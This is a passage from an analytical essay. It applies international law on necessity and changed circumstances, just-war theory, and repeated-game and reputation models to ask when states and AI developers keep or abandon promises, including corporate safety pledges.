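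The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary, since such interests go beyond a state's existence. But they rejected its plea of necessity. The dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term, and a "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain to happen. Hungary also had other remedies, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or purifying the river water, and their higher cost did not excuse it from using them. Hungary had also helped to bring the situation about. Even a successful plea would only have suspended its duties until the necessity ended.

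In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Its stated reason would fail this test, because the company said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Companies, like states, can still act on such a fear. But if the vital-interest condition counts every expected danger, however remote or unlikely, it becomes almost impossible to refute. An expected danger should therefore count only if the evidence available at the time indicated that it was near and probable.

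### Changed circumstances

A separate rule, Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lets a party end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must have been unforeseen and must radically transform the duties still to be performed.

Hungary tried this plea as well, citing the end of socialism, new environmental knowledge and the project's falling profitability. The International Court of Justice held that none of these had transformed the bargain. The judges also noted that the states negotiating the Vienna Convention had declined to count serious financial difficulties as impossibility of performance, which is a ground for ending a treaty.

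In 1961, Iceland agreed with Britain that either country could take a dispute over any further extension of Iceland's fishing limits to the International Court of Justice. When Iceland later moved to extend its limits from 12 to 50 nautical miles and Britain sued, Iceland replied that its "vital interests" were involved and that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction.

In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)*, the International Court of Justice in 1973 cited a traditional view that a change is fundamental or vital if it threatens "the existence or vital development of one of the parties". Nobody disputed that Iceland depended exceptionally on fish, but the two countries disagreed about whether modern fishing endangered the stocks. Britain argued that Iceland had exaggerated the danger, because trawlers had become more efficient but fewer, and the total catch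 of bottom-living fish had changed little since 1960.

The judges left this open. They reasoned that even a real threat to the fish would not alter Iceland's promise to let a court hear the dispute, and they upheld their jurisdiction by fourteen votes to one. The ruling separates a government's promise to limit its conduct from its promise to let someone else judge its excuse for breaking that limit, though a government in danger might want to abandon both. Iceland kept neither promise, and according to a later International Court of Justice summary, it took no part in any phase of the case.

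### Clauses that let an actor judge for itself

Some treaties let a state that wants to withdraw judge for itself whether its vital interests are at stake. Under the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify those events.

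Nothing in Article X lets another party overrule that decision, so a government can invoke a danger that it has exaggerated or provoked. The notice period limits this abuse a little by giving other states time to question the reasons, bargain or threaten. The clause may also have persuaded cautious governments to join. But invoking the clause shows only that a government wants to leave, so a researcher who took its declaration as proof of danger would again be reasoning in a circle.

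The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) reports that the judges found it would generally break the laws of war, but could not say whether it would be lawful in the most extreme case, self-defence when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opponents had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons existed, so the minority included judges who thought the law stricter than the majority did. Because the Court left the question open, a threatened nuclear state in practice judges for itself whether its survival is at stake.

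Moral philosophers have found it just as hard to agree on an exception. Michael Walzer argued that a nation fighting a just war may attack enemy civilians if it has no other way to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. He called this a "supreme emergency", and the usual example is the British bombing of German cities in the early 1940s. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends this as a tightly limited exception. Others hold that no circumstances can override the protection of civilians, as Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*.

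Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, also attacks the exception on practical grounds. He argues that military necessity can't require attacks on civilians, because sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military. If he is right, a nation in mortal danger can still have no excuse for attacking civilians, because doing so would not save it. No court rules on a supreme emergency during the bombing, so the leaders who want the exception decide whether they qualify.

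In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer was more specific about when a state may strike first. He required a "sufficient threat", which consists of a clear intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He meant this to be less strict than Webster's standard. Outsiders can often observe preparations before anyone acts, so they can check at least that part of his test.

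The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that a state cannot plead necessity for breaking the laws of war unless a rule explicitly provides for it, because these laws are meant for emergencies. The same reasoning could apply to a safety pledge that a company made in anticipation of a race among developers. Ordinary competition would not excuse dropping the pledge, because competition was the reason for making it.

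### What survival means for a firm

The law prevents rivals from seizing an AI company by force. The company is more likely to fail because it loses customers, staff and investors, which usually takes months or years and shows up in its accounts. It is therefore easier to estimate how close the danger is for a firm than for a state.

Bankruptcy is also less final than conquest. Many countries let a bankrupt firm keep trading under a court's protection while it reorganises its debts. If that fails, the owners lose their investment and the employees lose their jobs, but the employees can take their skills to another company. Morgenthau defends broken promises on the grounds that a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. This defence therefore has much less force for a company. Sloane thinks that even for states, the law should now put human welfare ahead of preserving the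 state for its own sake.

Acquisition ends a firm's independence, so it counts as the loss of a vital interest. Yet owners often welcome it, whereas governments almost never willingly give up their countries' independence. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory kept operating within Google. A threatened takeover may alarm managers, who would lose control, far more than shareholders, who would receive a good price. Whether a firm treats its independence as vital therefore depends partly on who runs it.

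Losing a technical lead does not end a company's existence or independence. Nokia lost its lead in mobile phones and sold its handset business to Microsoft in 2014, but it survived as a maker of network equipment.

### Whether falling behind threatens survival

An AI developer might answer that companies in its industry recover less easily from falling behind. Training frontier models is expensive, and investors fund it because they expect future models that customers will prefer. If a pause puts the company behind, it may lose revenue and its best researchers, and its next model may be delayed further. A company that depends on a larger one for computing power could lose its independence well before it ran out of money.

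But if losing the lead were fatal, every developer except the leader would soon disappear. The industry has instead had several serious competitors for years. A company that falls behind can also raise more money, specialise or cut its costs, and under the standard in the Danube case, such remedies count even if they are expensive. The argument also has the same problem as Mearsheimer's theory, because if any loss of relative position threatens survival, so does every promise that puts the party making it at a disadvantage.

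Falling behind makes more sense as a possible cause of elimination than as a form of it. Suppose a pause has a 30 percent chance of leaving a company with a lasting lag, and such a lag raises its risk of collapse or forced sale within two years by 20 percentage points. The extra risk is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percentage points, minus any risk of a ruinous accident that the pause removes. The figure would be lower for a company with ample cash and could be much higher for one that must raise money next month on the strength of a new model. The same pledge can therefore affect a vital interest of one developer but not of another.

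Some leaders argue instead that their company's position protects everyone else. They believe they are more careful than their rivals, so they see losing the lead as a danger to the world. Anthropic's fear that less careful developers would set the pace is one example. This argument may be sincere, and it may be correct, but it raises the stakes far beyond the firm's survival, so almost any promise looks small by comparison.

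Hungary also claimed to be protecting something more important than its own convenience, and the judges still asked it to prove that the danger was imminent and that it had no alternative. A developer would face a further problem, because it helped to create the danger by joining the race.

The chapter *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a nation's enemies could invoke Walzer's exception too. The same question is awkward for AI companies, because if each believes it is the most careful, each has the same excuse for dropping its pledges, and at most one of them is right. A leader who sincerely makes this argument should be willing to accept it from a rival, and to give up the lead to a company that is plainly more careful.

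### What rival accounts predict

Researchers can compare the predictions of different theories once they measure the danger an actor faces separately from how it behaves. Stakes are low when keeping a promise disadvantages an actor but poses no near-term threat to its existence or independence. They are high when keeping the promise adds a substantial, near-term risk of elimination that the actor could remove only by breaking it.

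Realists and constructivists are not the only scholars with an explanation. Game theorists who study repeated dealings expect an actor to keep a promise as long as future cooperation is worth more to it than breaking the promise now. Organisational theorists explain an actor's behaviour by its internal plans, routines and division of responsibility. Germany's dependence on a single war plan fits this explanation, as do the safety tests that Anthropic finished three days late.

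A promise broken when the stakes are high does little to show which of these accounts is right, because all of them can explain it. Promises kept when the stakes are high, or broken when they are low, are better evidence. Any single case may have an unusual cause, so the last column of the table describes patterns across many comparable cases.

| Account | Low stakes | High stakes | What would count against it |
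|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Actors keep promises that suit them. In the strict version, which adopts the vital-interest condition, they keep all of them. | Actors abandon the promise, whatever they said or believed before. | Actors often keep promises although they know that doing so seriously endangers them. Frequent abandonment in safety would refute the strict version. |
| Repeated-game | Actors keep promises if they expect to meet again and others can detect and punish a breach. | Actors usually break the promise, because an eliminated actor gains nothing from future cooperation. They keep it if punishment would be just as deadly. | Actors behave the same whether or not breaches are visible and further dealings are likely. |
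| Constructivist | Actors that have made a norm part of their identity keep it even when a breach would pay and stay secret. | Some of these actors still refuse to break it. Others break it but treat the breach as a wrong that needs repair. | Actors with a long attachment to the norm break it as readily as newcomers in the same danger. |
| Organisational | Promises erode through missed deadlines, tight budgets and staff who lack the power to insist on them. | Actors follow the plans they already have, even if these fit the danger badly. | Conduct follows the size of the danger closely, and changes of plan, staff or procedure make no difference. |

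## When repeated dealings make a promise worth keeping

Hobbes gave an early argument that self-interest can be enough to make someone keep a promise. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole accepts that breaking an agreement is unjust, but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it would benefit them. He is thinking especially of a prize, such as a kingdom, so large that whoever wins it can ignore "the power of other men".

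Hobbes replied that in a state of war nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks an agreement shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will then take him into their confederation only by mistake, and he can't rely on their mistakes to keep him safe. Even if he wins a kingdom by treachery, he had no good reason to expect success, and he has taught others to take it from him in the same way.

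Hobbes limited this reply to agreements in which the other side has already done its part or some power can enforce the agreement. The reply also works only if others notice the breach and the breaker needs their help, so a state strong enough to do without allies has less reason to fear breaking a promise. Game theorists have since quantified the argument, so we can calculate how large the gain from a breach must be for the Foole to be right.

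### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0), with no known last round. Each multiplies a future payoff by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 if it comes one round later and 2.43 if two rounds later. The discount factor can also reflect doubt about whether the relationship will last. A perfectly patient player who sees a 10 percent chance that each round will be the last also has a δ of 0.9.

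Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ *T* − δ(*T* − *P*), and rearranging this gives

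δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, for the promise to be worth keeping. At a δ of 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14, so both players keep it even though neither has scruples and nobody enforces the agreement.

The political scientist James Fearon reached the same condition with a continuous-time model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). There, the relevant discount covers the time it takes to detect a breach and respond. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the defector collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, the promise can survive a delay of six rounds but not seven.

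Grim trigger is an unusually harsh punishment. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move, so a defector can restore cooperation by accepting the sucker's payoff for one round. Because this punishment is milder, cooperation requires a δ of at least two thirds.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin examined a weakness of harsh punishments in 1989. After a breach, both players would do better to resume cooperating than to punish each other forever, but if they expect to resume, the threat of punishment loses much of its force. A rival's threat never to cooperate again is therefore hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the rival itself.

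### Many possible outcomes

In this game, each player can secure at least 1 per round whatever the other does. According to the folk theorem, if the game is repeated and the players are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above that minimum can result from an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Mutual cooperation is one such equilibrium, but permanent mutual defection is another at every value of δ. Some equilibria are also very unequal. Suppose one player defects every other round, the other always cooperates, and both respond to any departure from this pattern with grim trigger. At a δ of 0.9, the exploited player accepts an average of about 1.5 a round because refusing would bring only 1.

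Two patient rivals can therefore keep a promise, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will. Game theorists are also open to the criticism that Legro and Moravcsik made of realists, because the theorem lets them attribute a kept promise to one equilibrium and a broken promise to another.

Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments to find out which strategies would do well in practice. Programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another for the same four payoffs. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both, even though it was the simplest entry. In the first tournament, programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

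These results depended on who entered. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. The tournaments also left out two serious dangers, since no program could misread another's move or knock a rival out of a match. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

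### Putting survival into the calculation

Realists would object that the basic game leaves out the case they care about, in which a player may not survive to collect the next payoff. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a political scientist, argues that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. The calculation can include elimination, but the result depends on how it accounts for a vital interest.

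**A large one-off gain.** Suppose that in one round, defecting would bring *D* more than cooperating, instead of the usual 2. From the next round on, the defector would get 1 instead of 3. The player resists only if

*D* ≤ δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ),

which is 18 at a δ of 0.9. This assumes that the opportunity comes once, that payoffs then return to normal and that the defector survives to face the full punishment. A government might face such a choice if it could seize a valuable piece of territory but would lose a trading partner for good.

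In a 1986 model by the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, firms that have agreed to keep prices high are most tempted to undercut one another in a boom, when there are many customers to win and retaliation will come later, when demand is likely to be lower. The firms preserve their agreement by setting a lower price during booms, which reduces the gain from cheating. Similarly, an actor that weakens a promise under pressure may be trying to save it, and one sign of this is that it restores the original terms when the pressure eases. The model assumes that a boom doesn't predict future demand. If booms tended to last, retaliation would hurt more, and the firms would have less need to lower their price.

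**A prize that ends the game.** Now suppose that a defector wins a prize *W* and puts itself beyond retaliation. *W* includes everything the winner will ever get, so the promise holds only if

*W* ≤ *R*/(1 − δ),

which is 30. This is the Foole's case. Hobbes's answer that treachery usually fails makes a difference to the result. If the attempt works only half the time, and failure brings punishment worth 10, the promise holds until *W* exceeds 50. Germany's plan to defeat France quickly was partly an attempt to win such a prize, though its generals could not be sure of success. Some models of AI development races also give the winner a decisive and lasting lead.

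Fearon (2011), in the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that prisoner's dilemma models of arms races leave out the option of using the weapons. When he includes it, two equally matched states may build up arms until neither would gain enough from a sudden further build-up to justify it. This can make peace stable, but it is expensive. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, adds that the cost of deterrence makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays it. In the example here, if each player had to spend 1 per round on deterrence, cooperation would bring 2 instead of 3, and a prize above 20 would be enough to make a player break the promise.

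**A promise that endangers the actor.** Finally, suppose that in every round in which an actor keeps its promise, it has a probability *q* of being eliminated before the next. It then expects *R*/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)) from keeping the promise. Defecting removes the danger but brings retaliation, so it is still worth 14. The promise holds when

3/(1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)) ≥ 14,

and it fails once *q* exceeds about 13 percent. This assumes that the risk is the same in every round, that defecting removes all of it, and that elimination costs the actor nothing beyond its future payoffs.

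The result changes considerably if the actor faces the same risk of elimination whether or not it breaks the promise. The risk then only reduces the number of future rounds the actor can expect, and the promise holds until the risk exceeds about 44 percent a round.

The table gives the largest gain, prize or risk that the promise can withstand at different discount factors.

| δ | One-off gain, *D* | Prize that ends the game, *W* | Risk from keeping the promise, *q* per round |
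|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 15 | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 30 | 12.7% |
| 0.99 | 198 | 300 | 1.9% |

A more patient actor can resist a larger gain from breaking a promise, because it cares more about the cooperation it would lose. But when keeping the promise threatens the actor's survival, great patience makes the actor less willing to keep it. A very patient actor cares a lot about being alive in the distant future, even if it would spend that future being punished for breaking the promise. The usual advice to make actors care more about the future therefore fails in the case that realists consider most important.

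### Where realists and game theorists disagree

A realist could accept all three calculations and still object to the numbers. Elimination may be far worse than a future payoff of zero, since conquest can mean that a state's people die or become slaves. Suppose it brings an additional loss of *L*. At a δ of 0.9, the promise then fails once *q* exceeds

1.6/(12.6 + 0.9*L*).

The limit falls from 12.7 to about 1.6 percent if *L* is 100, and to below 0.2 percent if *L* is 1,000. Mearsheimer treats *L* as close to infinite, while institutionalists assume that it is finite and that the added risk is often small. They disagree about how bad elimination would be and how much risk promises add, and researchers can try to estimate at least the added risk.

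The calculations are harder to reconcile with the vital-interest condition. At a δ of 0.9, a self-interested actor offered a one-off gain of 19 would break its promise even if its existence and independence were secure. If elimination means losing only its future payoffs, the actor would also keep a promise that added a 5 percent risk of elimination per round, even though its chance of surviving ten rounds would then be only about 60 percent.

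Promises broken when survival was not at stake are therefore a problem for strict realists but not for repeated-game theorists, who can attribute them to impatience. Theorists can misuse this explanation, because nobody observes δ, a government's patience, directly. Inferring that a government was impatient because it broke its word is as circular as a realist's claim that survival must have been at stake. Better evidence of patience would be how long the leaders expected to stay in office, or whether the two sides had other business that would bring them together again.

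### Last rounds, larger groups and mistakes

Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since they will defect in the last round whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so they never cooperate.

Fearon notes that this argument is fragile because it depends on both players knowing exactly when the game will end and knowing that the other knows. David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperation can last for most of a long but finite game if each player sees even a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat. If players expect the end to come soon but don't know exactly when, a promise can still weaken gradually as δ falls. A developer that expects one company to win the AI race within two years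 has less reason to worry about its rivals' goodwill after that.

Adding players usually makes cooperation harder. Suppose *n* identical firms share a market equally at a high price, and any of them can take the whole market for one round by slightly undercutting the others. If the others respond with a price war that leaves no profit, the agreement holds only when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8, and ten need 0.9. A price war also hurts the firms that kept the agreement, whereas Hobbes's confederates can exclude a traitor and go on cooperating. A larger group that can identify and exclude a defector can therefore sustain cooperation at a lower δ than this formula requires.

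Mistakes disrupt agreements even if nobody wants to cheat. In a model that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms secretly choose how much to produce and observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms increase production for a fixed period, which lowers the price further, and then return to the agreement.

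In equilibrium, no firm in this model ever cheats, and each knows that the others haven't. They must still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise cheating would become profitable. A breakdown of cooperation therefore doesn't prove that someone broke a promise. Porter found in an earlier study that prices in an American railway cartel of the 1880s switched between cooperative periods and price wars.

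Yared (2010) applied similar methods to war between countries that cannot commit themselves and have different information. His model can produce temporary wars as well as total war. A permanent punishment like grim trigger is especially harmful when information is poor. If each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two players who never cheat have only about a 36 percent chance of still cooperating after twenty rounds. Shorter punishments sacrifice less cooperation but are also weaker deterrents to cheating.

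In Green and Porter's model, price wars begin when demand is unexpectedly low, because firms have poor information about what their rivals are doing. In Rotemberg and Saloner's, firms lower their prices when demand is high, because everyone can see that the temptation to undercut is strong. Better monitoring would help a great deal in the first model but not at all in the second, where firms already know what their rivals are doing.

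### Relative gains as a result of danger

Grieco's 1988 article, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that institutionalists of this school misunderstand how anarchy inhibits cooperation. Repetition can partly offset the weight, *w*, that he thought states give to the gap between their partners' gains and their own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector who exploits a cooperator now values the result at 5 + 5*w*, so grim trigger works when

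δ ≥ (2 + 5*w*)/(4 + 5*w*).

The threshold is 0.5 when *w* is 0 and 0.78 when *w* is 1, and it approaches 1 as *w* grows. Caring about relative gains therefore makes promises harder to keep, but patient players can still keep them unless they care about almost nothing else.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether *w* should be an assumption. In his model, each state wants only to do as well as it can, but a state that gains more in one period may be able to use its advantage against the other in the next. When states would lose little by fighting, this danger prevents cooperation, even though neither cares about its rival's gains as such. When they would lose a lot, the same states can cooperate. The blog post draws the same lesson from a later article by Powell, which treats a state's concern for relative gains as a result of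 how secure it is.

Powell's argument makes the realist claim easier to test, because a state's worry about relative gains should grow when force becomes easier to use or more effective. Fearon similarly argues that a relative-gains problem exists only if a state fears that its partner will use its new strength against it and the partner cannot credibly promise not to. In his view, Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and the European Community shows hard bargaining over who would get more, but little fear of later threats or extortion.

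Snidal (1991) argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains is mainly an obstacle between two actors. If so, adding actors can make them worry less about one another's gains, but it can also make their agreement harder to enforce. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how easily the group can identify and exclude an actor that cheats.

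### A long future also hardens bargaining

Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can keep it, and the folk theorem implies that they will often have many to choose from. Fearon argues that a long future makes this choice harder. In his model, two states first bargain over two deals, each favouring a different state. Both lose by waiting, but each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

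When leaders are patient, either deal is easier to enforce, but they also value the better deal more and lose less by waiting for it. In one of Fearon's examples, winning the argument is worth 20 percent more than losing it, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted the future by only 1 percent a year, the same formula would give an average wait of ten years.

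This result is less certain than the grim-trigger condition because the model has only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually propose a compromise. Fearon acknowledges that in standard bargaining models, states agree immediately if they can make any offer and know each other's position. If they are uncertain about each other, they may agree quickly or only after a long delay. He therefore expects damaging standoffs only in some cases.

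He does cite evidence that states often struggle more over terms than over cheating. In a study of the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the talks. But governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so researchers who study only serious negotiations will miss the hardest cases and find few problems with enforcement.

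The same selection affects promises already made. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states choose how much to promise based on what they expect to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance may therefore mean that the promises required little. Fearon adds that when enforcement looks hopeless, states may still sign vague agreements for political purposes, which a government can keep for decades without giving up anything it wanted.

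## Reputation and devices that bind the promiser

A vague promise that a government can keep for decades without giving anything up does little for its reputation, because anyone could have kept it. Keeping a demanding promise can impress even people outside the agreement. Under grim trigger, the wronged party punishes a breach. Reputation brings in third parties, who watch how an actor treats someone else, revise their beliefs about it, and then decide whether to ally with it, work for it or buy from it.

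Retaliating against a breach may hurt the wronged party, but third parties can punish it without sacrificing anything, because they protect themselves by avoiding an unreliable partner. However, they usually know less about what happened, and they may not mind a breach that did them no harm.

Safety pledges depend on onlookers for enforcement more than treaties do. An AI developer makes its pledges to the public, and most of the public cannot punish a broken pledge by withdrawing cooperation. The penalty has to come largely from employees, customers, investors and legislators.

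### Imitating an honest actor

Reputation can restrain selfish actors even if almost nobody is sincere. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied two players who know exactly how many rounds they will play and should therefore defect from the start. They then changed one assumption, so that the first player sees a small probability, *h*, that the second can only play tit for tat and is therefore, in practice, an honest partner.

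A selfish second player now has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If it defects while the first player cooperates, both players know that it isn't the honest type, and they defect in every remaining round. If it imitates tit for tat, the first player stays unsure of its type and has good reason to keep cooperating. While many rounds remain, this continued cooperation is worth more than the one-off gain from defecting, so the selfish player behaves exactly as the honest one would. Near the end, too little future cooperation remains to outweigh that gain, and the imitation breaks down.

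The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on *h* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the earlier payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/*h* rounds remain, leaving out equilibria that could be improved for one player without making the other worse off. If *h* is 10 percent, defection can occur only in the last 63 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. The true number may be much smaller. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the first player is certain that its partner is honest, although defection should then occur only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how people play.

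Even if the first player knows that the second is selfish, the second keeps pretending otherwise as long as it isn't sure that the first knows. The first pretends to believe it, because both gain from the pretence. A safety pledge might work the same way in an industry where most insiders privately doubt it, until some event makes their doubts public.

The result is weaker if the players are unsure about each other's preferences rather than about whether a player follows a fixed rule. In a second version of the model, each player sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as in a stag hunt. Cooperation can then last almost to the end, but it can also fail from the start. It always fails if both players know that one of them is selfish.

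### How much a kept promise reveals

Because selfish actors imitate sincere ones, good conduct is only sometimes informative. Suppose that observers think 10 percent of AI developers are sincere and always keep their promises. The rest are opportunists, who keep a promise when it suits them. A cheap promise, such as publishing a safety policy, suits an opportunist 95 percent of the time. If a developer keeps it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the developer is sincere:

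0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.105.

The observers started at 10 percent and are now at 10.5 percent. Now suppose the promise is to delay a profitable model, which an opportunist would do only 20 percent of the time. If the developer keeps that promise, the probability becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.357.

Honoring one promise that is hard to keep is therefore stronger evidence than honoring a long series of easy ones. If each decision is independent, honoring ten easy promises in a row raises the probability only to about 16 percent, while honoring two hard ones raises it to about 74 percent.

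This assumes that observers know what the promiser gave up to keep the promise. If a company announces that it has delayed a model for safety reasons, but the model wasn't ready to sell, an opportunist would have made the same announcement. Observers who overestimate what the company gave up by delaying will trust it too much.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

An actor that can't wait years to build a reputation can change its own incentives instead. After 1945 the United States had to persuade the Soviet Union that it would go to war for distant allies. Reiter (2025), in a study of tied hands, recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to explain how a state can make such commitments believable by limiting its own freedom to back out. The classic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Because the army can no longer retreat, its enemy gains nothing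 by trying to frighten it into retreating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could post a bond of 3 and forfeit it by defecting. Defecting on a cooperator would then bring 2 instead of 5, and defecting on a defector would bring −2 instead of 1, so cooperating would be the player's best choice whatever the rival did. But a rival that had posted no bond could defect and collect 5, leaving the bound player with 0. Binding oneself is therefore safe in this game only if the rival does the same, or if the player forfeits the bond only for defecting on a cooperator.

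An actor that has bound itself completely can't back out if keeping the promise later threatens its survival. Self-help actors therefore have a reason to avoid the strongest commitment devices or to build in exits, such as the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by spending up front on a measure such as mobilising troops. A leader who threatens publicly ties his hands if voters would punish him for backing down. Scholars call this punishment an audience cost.

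The two methods affect a promise differently. Tying hands with a penalty of *c* changes the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *k* + *d* ≥ *b*, to

*k* + *d* ≥ *b* − *c*,

so the promise withstands more pressure. A sunk cost reduces the value of keeping the promise (*k*) and the value of breaking it (*b*) by the same amount, because the actor has paid it either way, and the condition stays the same. What it can do is inform observers. If being trusted is worth 60 to a sincere developer and only 20 to an opportunist that will soon give itself away, then spending 30 makes sense for the sincere developer alone.

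Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost, those that an actor pays in instalments and those that it can later reduce. In his experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more believable when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

### Commitment devices in AI companies

Most of the arrangements that AI developers point to as evidence of good faith combine the two methods, in different proportions.

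| Arrangement | Cost paid now | Cost of a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board or trust with a say over safety | Managers give up some control | Directors may object, resign or dismiss managers | Directors can approve the breach |
| A published safety policy | Very little | Criticism and embarrassment | The company can rewrite the policy |
| Staff who joined because of a promise | Little, or even a saving if they accept lower pay | Resignations and harder recruitment | Staff may accept the company's excuse, or own shares that gain from the breach |
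| Money spent on safeguards | The full amount | None, because the money has gone | Past spending doesn't stop a later breach |

Unlike an ordinary sunk cost, money spent on safeguards can make a promise cheaper to keep. Once a company has built good defences against theft of its model weights, keeping a promise to maintain them costs less, so *k* rises. But if a safety filter checks every query, the company pays to run it for as long as it keeps the promise, and can save money at any time by switching it off.

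Boards and staff can also oppose each other. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The dispute was not simply about a safety pledge, but it shows that directors may be unable to use their formal power over a company if the staff side with the managers.

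Anthropic's 2023 policy bound the company only loosely. Its amendment procedure could delay changes and subject them to scrutiny, but it couldn't prevent a change that the board supported, such as the withdrawal of the promise to pause.

### Whether reputation works between states

Leaders often say they must stand firm to protect their country's reputation. They usually mean a reputation for resolve, or willingness to risk war. This differs from a reputation for honesty because a state can back down in a dispute without having promised anything. Research on resolve still bears on promises because it examines whether governments judge one another by past conduct at all.

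In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He drew on social psychology to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's behaviour to circumstances when they welcome it and to character when they resent it. They welcome an adversary's backing down, so they don't expect it to happen again, but they resent its standing firm. An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for firmness but not for weakness. But if people explain unwelcome behaviour by character, a broken promise might well damage the promiser's reputation among those it hurt.

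Daryl Press examined how German leaders assessed British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s. He found that they believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, whatever the two countries had done before. In a passage of his book quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, he observed that leaders keep their own commitments to protect their credibility but ignore whether their adversaries keep theirs. If he is right, leaders overestimate the value of reputation, but their concern for it may still make them keep their word.

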